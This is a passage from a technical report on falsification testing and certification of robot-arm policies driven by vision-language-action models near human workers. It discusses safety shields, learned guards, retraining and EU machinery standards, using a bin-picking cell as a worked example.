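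The opposite can also happen. A policy that has learned to slow down near hands may never trigger the safety function, so nobody notices that the integrator entered the wrong stopping time. The mistake becomes dangerous when an update makes the policy faster or an unfamiliar scene confuses it. A tester can look for each kind of problem separately:

| System under test | What the search looks for | What the search varies |
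|---|---|---|
| Policy with protection switched off | Violations of the limit | Scene, instruction and worker's movements |
| Policy with protection switched on | Scenarios that trigger the protection most often | Scene, instruction and worker's movements |
| Protection, with commands that drive the arm straight at the hand | Violations despite the protection | Human speed, sensor delay, blind spots and braking time |

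The number of interventions matters because safety functions sometimes fail. If a safety function fails once in every 10,000 times it is triggered, and the policy triggers it 50 times an hour, it will fail about every 200 hours. If the policy triggers it once an hour, it will fail about every 10,000 hours. A policy can therefore be a poor choice even if the safety function caught every mistake in the test.

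A search for failures of the protection should go beyond the values that its designers assumed. The bin's separation distance of 1.04 m is based on a hand speed of at most 1.6 m/s. At 2.0 m/s, the arm would need 1.20 m. An extra 0.1 seconds of sensor delay, with the hand still at 1.6 m/s, would raise the distance to 1.30 m. It helps to report the smallest departure from the assumptions that causes a violation, since a failure at a hand speed of 1.7 m/s is much more worrying than one at 5 m/s.

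### A constraint layer for VLA models

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, built a layer called AEGIS that corrects a VLA model's commands without retraining it. A vision-language model names the single most critical obstacle, and an object detector and depth cameras locate it. The program then fits one ellipsoid around the obstacle and another around the gripper. If h is the distance between them and ḣ is the rate at which it changes, each command must satisfy

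ḣ ≥ −10h

The gripper may approach at up to 0.5 m/s when it is 5 cm away and at up to 0.1 m/s when it is 1 cm away. The layer leaves safe commands unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with the closest command that meets the condition. Engineers call a function used this way a control barrier function.

Hu and colleagues tested the layer with π0.5 on SafeLIBERO, a fixed benchmark of 1,600 episodes. The episodes included household objects near the target or in the arm's path, but no people.

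| Setting | Collision-free, without → with AEGIS | Task success, without → with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Layer controls position only | 18.7% → 77.9% | 50.9% → 68.1% |
| Layer controls position and rotation | 17.1% → 68.9% | 57.8% → 67.5% |
| Position and rotation, long tasks only | 16.5% → 59.8% | 54.3% → 46.3% |

Average success rose with the safety layer partly because the unprotected arm often knocked over obstacles, which then hid the target. On the long tasks, success fell when the layer controlled both position and rotation. Hu and colleagues observed that the layer can push the arm into positions that are rare in the training data, such as high above the table, where the policy may behave erratically. A search on the unprotected policy might never reach these states. The success figures also include episodes with a collision, because a collision did not end the run.

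Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle, assuming that the ellipsoid representing it encloses all of it. The proof doesn't cover the rest of the arm. With full control, 31 per cent of episodes still contained a collision, mainly because of errors in identifying, locating or measuring the obstacle, and occasionally because another part of the arm hit it. To remove noise, the program discards the 20 per cent of measured points farthest from the obstacle's centre, which could include the fingertips of an outstretched hand.

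A search against this layer should therefore vary what the cameras can see and how close the elbow comes to a person, as well as the gripper's path. Moving hands add another difficulty. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), which tests a different filter on SafeLIBERO, points out that when filters locate obstacles only at the start of a run, those locations soon become outdated if the scene changes. Using a vision-language model to watch for contact would not reliably solve this, since Wang and colleagues found that such models judge collisions poorly even with depth images.

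### A guard trained on failures

*RedVLA* presents a guard that predicts violations. At each step, a small neural network computes a risk score from the internal activations of the VLA model π0, and the guard halts the robot if the score exceeds a threshold.

The researchers collected 400 safe and 400 unsafe rollouts on ten tasks, and kept two tasks out of training. The unsafe rollouts came from their search for hazardous scenes. Half of the safe rollouts also contained a hazard, so the guard could not simply learn to stop whenever a hazard such as a knife was present.

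On the eight training tasks, the guard cut the violation rate from 90.9 to 31.4 per cent. On the two tasks not used in training, it cut the rate from 98.3 to 46.7 per cent, so nearly half of the violations remained. The success rate in scenes without hazards fell by about 4 percentage points on the training tasks and 10 on the other two.

The evaluation does not report a new search against the guarded policy. Such a search could target scenes where the margin is small but the guard's risk score is low, and it might well find more violations than these figures indicate.

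Halting is also not always safe. It prevents the accident when the arm is near a knife or has not yet reached a hand. But if the gripper has already trapped the worker's fingers against the wall of the bin, stopping the arm may keep them trapped.

### Provably safe shields near people

Some shields guarantee safety whatever the policy commands. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) presents one that stops the arm completely before a person comes within its range. They demonstrated it in simulation with recorded human motion.

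A later version, SARA shield, permits contact at low energy. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, describe the check that it performs in every control cycle:

1. Add a complete braking manoeuvre to the next short piece of planned movement.
2. Compute every place that the arm and each part of the person's body could reach before the arm has stopped.
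3. If these regions overlap, determine whether the arm could trap the body part, and compare the arm's kinetic energy with the limit for that type of contact.
4. Carry out the movement if it passes. Otherwise, follow the last braking manoeuvre that did.

The arm starts from a safe state and always has a verified way to stop, so the guarantee continues from one cycle to the next. A search that varies only the policy's commands should find no violation unless the shield's program contains an error. It is more useful to test the assumptions behind the proof:

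- No part of the body approaches the arm faster than 1.6 m/s.
- The errors and delays in measuring the person's position stay within known bounds.
- The arm follows its planned path to within a known error.
- The person does not actively move into harmful contact.
- The shield has a model of every surface against which the arm could trap somebody.

A worker who stumbles towards the arm could break the fourth assumption. The fifth is especially important in the bin. For a tool shaped like a thin metal sheet, SARA shield allows 0.11 joules of energy if the tool could trap a hand and 0.9 joules if the hand is free. If the integrator left the bin's wall out of the model, the shield could allow about eight times too much energy. The safe limit also depends on the shape of the load. A shield configured for a blunt gripper allows 0.49 joules against a trapped hand, more than four times the limit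 for the edge of a sheet-metal bracket the gripper might be holding.

Thumm and colleagues measured the force a real arm exerted in simulated contacts with five body parts, using four tool shapes. They took five measurements for each combination, and none exceeded its limit. However, they entered the person's position by hand, so these tests did not check whether the sensors would have found the person in time. In a separate experiment, the arm struck a pendulum, and the energy it transferred also stayed within the limits.

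The settings of simpler shields also need testing. *ContactRL* (2025) limits a learned policy's kinetic energy to 0.30 joules, a value chosen empirically from safe force limits. This is below SARA shield's 0.49-joule limit for blunt contact with a hand, but nearly three times its limit for a hand trapped by a thin sheet. The calculation assumes a moving mass of 0.93 kg, which permits a speed of 0.80 m/s. If the effective mass were 2 kg, the energy at that speed would be more than twice the 0.30-joule limit.

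No published study appears to have run a falsification search against a provably safe shield for a robot arm near people. For humanoid robots, *Not an Accident* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven safety filters in simulation and found violations with all of them. It reports that the filters' guarantees hold only if the safety parameters are set correctly.

### Retraining the policy

Fan and colleagues used their safety scores to retrain π0.5 on ten tabletop tasks, again without people. Of 1,600 runs of the policy, 1,577 succeeded, but 202 of these broke a safety rule, nearly always by moving another object more than 5 mm. They then formed 607 pairs of safe and unsafe successes, each from the same starting state, and used preference training to adjust the policy to favour the safe run's actions in each pair.

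In 200 test episodes with new starting states, the share of safe episodes rose from 85.0 per cent to an average of 90.8 per cent across three training runs, so about three fifths of the violations remained. The individual results were 94.5, 89.5 and 88.5 percent, so random variation in training made a considerable difference. Average task success fell slightly, from 99.5 to 98.7 per cent.

Other ways of retraining reduced violations on one task but not on others. The table shows how many of the 20 test episodes per task were successful but unsafe. In task 5 the robot picks up a bowl from a small dish, and in task 6 it picks up one beside a box of biscuits.

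| Task | Before retraining | Imitation of safe runs, mainly tasks 5 and 6 | Preference training, all pairs equally likely | Preference training, balanced by task (three runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2, 1, 2 |
| 5 | 15 | 8 | 6 | 5, 6, 8 |
| 6 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 4, 6, 8 |
| All ten tasks | 29 | 23 | 24 | 11, 16, 22 |

When all pairs were equally likely, 37 per cent of them came from task 5. Unsafe successes fell from 15 to 6 on that task but rose from 14 to 18 on the other nine. The increase is small enough to be due to chance, but a developer who tested only task 5 would have missed it. Balancing the pairs by task gave better results. However, Fan and colleagues also trained that version for longer and changed the makeup of the training batches, so balancing may not be the only reason.

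Adversarial training makes the search for failures part of training. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, trained a second network to make a humanoid robot fall by disturbing its sensor readings and motor commands. They alternated between improving this attacker and the robot's policy. They penalized the attacker for each disturbance, so it learned to act at vulnerable moments, such as the first step onto a staircase.

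A policy trained with random disturbances succeeded in 94.4 per cent of tests with random disturbances, but in none against a learned attacker. This shows how misleading a test can be when it uses the same mild disturbances as the training. After adversarial training, the policy succeeded in 95.7 per cent of tests against that type of attack. On a real robot, success on stairs rose from 45 to 85 per cent, with 20 trials per policy. The experiments involved no people and measured whether the robot stayed upright and completed its movement.

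Zhang and colleagues also found that training against an attacker that disturbs the robot at every moment can make the policy too conservative. The policy then performed worse without disturbances than the one trained with random disturbances. A bin-picking policy trained against constantly intruding hands might similarly learn to stop whenever a hand appears.

### Searching again after a repair

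Retraining can overfit to the failures found, so that the policy avoids those scenarios but still fails in similar ones. Suppose every counterexample in the bin involves a bare left hand near the wall. Retraining might teach the policy to stop for bare left hands there. It would then pass all the old scenarios and still hit a gloved right hand. Zhang and colleagues warn of a related problem in adversarial training, where a policy can overfit to an attacker that is too weak.

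Replaying the old counterexamples is still worthwhile, because a repeated failure shows that the repair did not work. A new search must then adapt to the repaired system, which may have different weaknesses. Khatiri and colleagues ran such a search for their newer navigation algorithm.

The new search should use fresh random numbers and include hands, objects and tasks that were not used in the repair. Its budget should be at least as large as the first search's, and it should preferably add a second search method. If the first search needed 40 rollouts on average to find a violation and the new one needs 600, the repair has made failures harder to find but has not removed them. The tester should run the search with and without the protective layer, because retraining can change how often the policy triggers it.

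Repeated repairs create a further risk. Suppose each search independently has a 20 per cent chance of missing a certain fault, and a developer makes five repairs that leave the fault in place, running one search after each. There is a 67 per cent chance that at least one search will miss it, so a developer who stops at the first clean result could easily release the faulty version. Three searches of the final version would all miss the fault only 0.8 per cent of the time.

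## Can falsification results support certification?

After a developer has repaired a policy and searched again without finding a violation, someone still has to decide whether people may work beside the robot. In Europe this is normally the integrator, the company that builds the finished cell. The integrator assesses the cell, declares that it meets the law and attaches the CE marking. Independent bodies have to take part only for certain products, so the first person to read a falsification report is likely to be the integrator's own safety engineer.

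### Who answers for the policy

A robot arm on its own counts as partly completed machinery, because it cannot perform a specific application until someone builds it into a larger system. ISO 10218-1 covers the arm at this stage, and ISO 10218-2 covers the finished application, including the gripper, the workpieces and the task program. In the bin-picking cell, the VLA model replaces the task program.

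ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the current edition of 10218-2, avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be verified and validated as collaborative. Zanella and colleagues link this change to a common belief that collaborative arms are safe by design, which leads companies to neglect other protection. A certificate for the arm provides very little information about how the arm will behave when a VLA model moves it.

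The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, also treats anyone who builds a machine for their own use as its manufacturer. A factory that buys an arm, downloads a VLA model and sets up the bin cell itself is therefore responsible for the whole cell. The model's developer may have no duties under this law. The regulation covers separately sold software if it is a safety component, meaning that it fulfils a safety function and the machine could run without it. A model that moves brackets has no safety function, and the cell cannot run without it.

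The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories that need assessment by a third party. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and another is machinery with such safety functions built in. A learned detector that stops the arm when it sees a hand would fit, but industrial robots as such are not among the six. If a laser scanner and a conventional speed limiter protect the worker, the integrator can normally assess the bin cell without a third party, whatever model drives the arm. If a learned guard like *RedVLA*'s protected the worker instead, a third party would probably have to assess the guard. It is open to argument whether "self-evolving" covers a network whose weights no longer change after training.

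The Commission may add to the list a category that presents a serious inherent risk if, among other possible grounds, the methods for assessing the risk of a new technology are uncertain. Poor test methods for learned policies could therefore become a reason to require outside assessment.

### Standards and law in December 2026

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 includes most of ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016). ISO/TS 15066 remains in print, but it still refers to the 2011 editions of ISO 10218, and ISO has marked it for revision since June 2025. In Britain, BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) adopts the new ISO text unchanged and replaces the 2011 edition of part 2.

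The new edition puts the calculation of the separation distance in a normative annex, which is binding on anyone who claims to follow the standard, and the limits for contact force and pressure in an informative annex, which gives guidance. Another informative annex covers validating applications that use power and force limiting. ISO/PAS 5672, published in 2023, describes how to measure force and pressure with an instrument that takes the place of the person.

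| Document | What it covers | Position in December 2026 | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1:2025 | The robot | Published | Not required |
| ISO 10218-2:2025 | The application and cell | Published | Not required; no clause or annex devoted to it |
| ISO/TS 15066:2016 | Collaborative applications | Published, due for revision | Not required |
| ISO 12100 | Risk assessment for all machinery | Published | Not required; the designer chooses how to look for hazards |
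| ISO/PAS 5672:2023 | Measuring contact force and pressure | Published | No substitute for the physical measurements it describes |
| Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 | Legal requirements for machinery | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Neither required nor excluded |

Many of the robots in the studies above fall outside ISO 10218-2, which excludes healthcare, household products, service robots that the public can approach, and the mobility of robots on mobile platforms. The standard covers the bin-picking arm but not the driving of the robot in the aisle.

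The Machinery Regulation will replace the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a guide from a German certification company, explains that there will be no period in which manufacturers can choose between them. Which one a robot cell must meet depends on the date it is placed on the market.

The regulation sets general goals, and EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU* notes that harmonised European standards supply most of the technical detail. A machine built to such a standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. The presumption applies only after the Commission has listed the standard in the EU's Official Journal, so an integrator should check the listing before relying on the 2025 edition.

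Some of the legal requirements would suit a falsification test. For example, a control system with self-evolving behaviour must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and a tester could write the movement space as an STL property. Others would not, such as the requirement that designers consider the psychological stress that working with a machine may cause, which neither a distance nor a force can measure.

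### The gap in the rules on AI

Until July 2026, the EU's AI Act was due to apply its own requirements directly to high-risk AI in machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) instead requires the Commission to write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's risk management rules, under which developers test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they set in advance. That could give systematic simulation a clearer legal role, but the Commission has yet to specify the details.

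In the meantime, AI systems that meet standards recognised under the AI Act will count as meeting the machinery requirements for high-risk AI. EUROGIP, a French occupational-safety body, notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that no harmonised machinery standards on AI exist yet, although the general safety requirements still apply in full.

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. They also fear that a narrower definition of "safety component" could leave out systems such as AI-supported braking. According to the 2026 regulation, an AI system fulfils a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended solely for automation or convenience do not qualify. An emergency brake should still qualify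 under that wording, but a VLA model that picks brackets would not, even if the brake is needed because of the model's mistakes.

### Four uses for the results

Falsification results are easiest to defend as a way to find hazards for the risk assessment. ISO 12100 requires the designer to identify hazards, judge the risks and reduce those that are unacceptable. According to Huck, engineers still do this largely from experience, with simple tools such as checklists. A counterexample gives them another possible hazard to investigate, and if it is a false alarm, they lose some time. The tester doesn't need a failure rate or coverage figure, as long as nobody treats the list of hazards as complete.

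Suppose a supplier claims that its policy never moves the gripper towards a visible hand. A single rollout in which it does so disproves the claim for the simulated robot, and replaying that rollout on hardware can show whether the real robot does the same. The tested system must also match the one the claim describes, including whether it has a speed limiter.

It is harder to show that a repair has reduced a known hazard. Suppose 27 of 30 independent searches find a case where the robot crushes a trapped hand before the repair, and none of 30 new searches does afterwards. The 3/n rule applies to whole searches with independent random seeds, but not to the rollouts within a search. With 95 per cent confidence, another search of the same kind would have at most a 10 per cent chance of finding a violation. This figure does not directly measure the risk to a worker during a shift.

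Comparing search results from before and after a repair also cancels some of the simulator's errors. If the simulator makes every impact 20 per cent too hard, it does so in both sets of searches. The comparison is much weaker if the repair depends on something the simulator models badly, such as soft padding on the gripper.

A numerical failure rate is the hardest result to defend. It requires independent runs, measured frequencies of workers' actions, and a simulator whose violation rate is known to match the real one. The bin cell lacks the last two, so a failure rate calculated for it now would mostly reflect the tester's assumptions.

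### Why a performance level is not a limit for the policy

Safety functions have numerical targets, but these do not automatically apply to the policy. ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, grades safety functions from performance level a to e. Level d, a common requirement for robot safety functions, corresponds to an average of one dangerous failure every one million to ten million hours. ISO 10218-2 has a normative annex on the performance that safety functions must reach.

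These rates mainly describe parts that break, such as a relay that sticks. Engineers calculate them from component lifetimes, redundancy and how well the system detects its own faults. For design and software mistakes, the standards mostly set requirements for how engineers develop and check the system. A VLA model that does not recognise a gloved hand will tend to repeat the mistake whenever the same scene occurs, even though no part has broken, so its failure rate depends on how often workers wear gloves. Redundancy does not help much, because a second copy of the model would miss the same hand.

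The number would also be the wrong target for a policy with independent protection. Suppose the policy commands an unsafe speed 50 times an hour and a speed limiter normally prevents the robot from reaching it. The limiter fails dangerously once in two million hours, and nobody notices a failure until the next check, which happens every 200 working hours. An unprotected violation will follow within minutes of a failure, so such violations begin about once in two million hours. That rate keeps the cell within the range for level d, despite the policy's frequent unsafe commands.

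If the policy needs the limiter only once in 10,000 hours, there is about a 1 per cent chance that it will need it during the average of 100 hours between a limiter failure and the next check. Unprotected violations then begin about once in 200 million hours. A better policy makes the cell safer, but level d does not imply any particular failure rate for the policy. Both calculations assume that the limiter covers the hazard and that its failures are independent of the policy's.

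If the integrator instead relies on the policy itself to slow the robot near hands, the policy acts as a safety function and would have to meet the required level. Demonstrating this by testing might take hundreds of years of failure-free operation.

### A safety-case fragment for the bin

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The University of York has published two guides for systems that learn. AMLAS covers a machine-learned component, from its safety requirements and training data to verification and deployment, and SACE covers an autonomous system in its surroundings. UL 4600, an American standard written mainly for self-driving vehicles, sets out what a safety case must address without prescribing a particular test or pass mark. EU machinery law does not explicitly require a safety case, but an integrator can include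 the argument in the technical documentation, alongside the risk assessment.

For the danger of crushing a hand against the wall of the bin, part of the case might look like this, with invented results:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | With protection switched on, the arm does not press a trapped hand with more than 140 N in normal work or foreseeable misuse |
| Argument | A safety function limits the arm to 0.12 m/s while a hand is in the bin, which gives 104 N in the collision model |
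| Evidence: safety function | Documentation for level d and a check of the speed setting on the installed robot |
| Evidence: measurement | 40 force measurements along the wall, the highest 118 N |
| Evidence: search | 30 searches of 1,500 rollouts without a violation; hand and moving arm were in the bin together in 31,000 of the 45,000 rollouts |
| Evidence: check of the search | 29 of 30 searches found a violation after the tester raised the speed setting to 0.25 m/s |
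| Assumptions | The sensor detects every hand in time; the simulator contains every surface that could trap a hand; the load is at most 1 kg; nobody has changed the policy |

This argument depends mostly on the speed limit and the measurements. The search looks for situations that get around the limit, such as when the gripper hides the hand from the sensor. Finding none would mean little without the last item of evidence, which shows that the same searches can find a fault when there is one. But a wrong speed setting is easy to find, so the tester should also plant a blind spot in the sensor's view and count how many searches find it.

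Some doubt about coverage will remain because the searches used only the movements that the tester listed, which may not include a worker reaching in with both hands or leaning on the edge of the bin. The 14,000 rollouts in which the hand and the moving arm were never in the bin at the same time add almost no support to the claim.

The measurements help with the sim-to-real gap, but the highest measured force is 13 per cent above the modelled one. If the simulator underestimates other contacts by as much, a simulated force of 124 N could be more than 140 N on the real arm. The tester should therefore rerun the searches with a limit of about 120 N. Lesage and Alexander insist that a safety case must show that the simulation represents the real system, which for trapped contact means comparing simulated and measured forces at several speeds and places.

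The checking program also needs evidence that its verdicts are correct. Lesage and Alexander tested each of their monitors on made-up event records whose correct verdicts they knew. Where they had to simplify a condition, they preferred a version that raised false alarms to one that missed hazards. The bin's checking program could be tested the same way before the first search.

The claim is also limited to force. A thin bracket edge could exceed the pressure limit at well under 140 N, so pressure needs its own claim and measurements.

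The last assumption, that nobody has changed the policy, will fail if the factory retrains it. The European Union counts a digital change as a substantial modification if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain further protective measures. One such measure is a new guard that requires changes to the safety control system. Searches before and after retraining would help show whether the risk had increased. The integrator should run them even if the change turns out not to be legally substantial.

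### How other industries judge a simulator

Regulators in other fields already accept simulation as evidence, provided that someone assesses the simulator. Under Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, the manufacturer of a fully automated vehicle may use simulation to help validate its driving system, but must then show that the simulation tools are credible, including how well they agree with physical tests. The UN's guidelines for automated driving combine simulation with track tests, road tests, an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring after release, so regulators never have to decide from simulated results alone.

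ASME V&V 40, published in 2018 for computer models of medical devices, is probably the most useful standard for judging simulations of robot cells. The developer first states what question the model should help answer and exactly how it will be used. The amount of evidence required then depends on how much the model influences the decision and how much harm a wrong decision could do.

By this reasoning, how much validation the bin simulator needs depends on its use. It needs little if it only suggests hazards for an engineer to investigate, but much more if the integrator wants to measure forces at five places instead of 40 and use simulated values for the rest, because an error could then result in a crushed finger. The four uses above are progressively harder to defend because each gives the simulator more influence on the final decision.

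NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, grades credibility from 0 to 4 on each of several factors, such as validation, the quality of the input data and the robustness of the results. A bin simulator might score well on the arm's motion but poorly on its data about human behaviour. An assessor could use the separate grades to decide which of the simulator's results to distrust.

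All of these schemes would need work before they could be applied to robot cells. Developers of automated vehicles can compare their simulated traffic with large amounts of recorded traffic, but there are few recordings of people reaching into bins next to moving robot arms.

### Supplement or formal evidence?

Huck intends his search method only as a supplement to existing hazard analysis, because it can miss hazards. He doesn't think the techniques in his thesis are ready for real-world use yet. They also take more effort than a checklist, and he thinks the extra effort is justified only for complex or highly critical systems.

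Huck also observes that established hazard analysis methods need people who understand how a system works inside, whereas simulation does not. Nobody has that understanding of a VLA model, which is a reason to give systematic simulation formal standing. An assessor who refuses to count simulation would have to judge the policy from a checklist and a few hours of watching it work, which aren't exhaustive either. A simulator can also run thousands of dangerous encounters without putting anybody at risk.

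Huck's reservations about crude human figures and simplified scenes may matter less as simulators improve. His point that a search cannot guarantee completeness will still hold, but it counts against claiming that no hazards remain, and much less against using a search to refute a claim or check a repair. For these purposes, a documented search with planted faults and hardware replays should count as evidence in its own right. Such a search should not replace force measurements or the validation of safety functions, and it cannot yet support an estimate of the failure rate.

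Assessors may hesitate to accept simulated rollouts because ISO 10218-2 has no annex for evaluating them. An assessor can compare an integrator's force measurements with the procedure in ISO/PAS 5672, but has to decide alone what would make 45,000 simulated rollouts credible.
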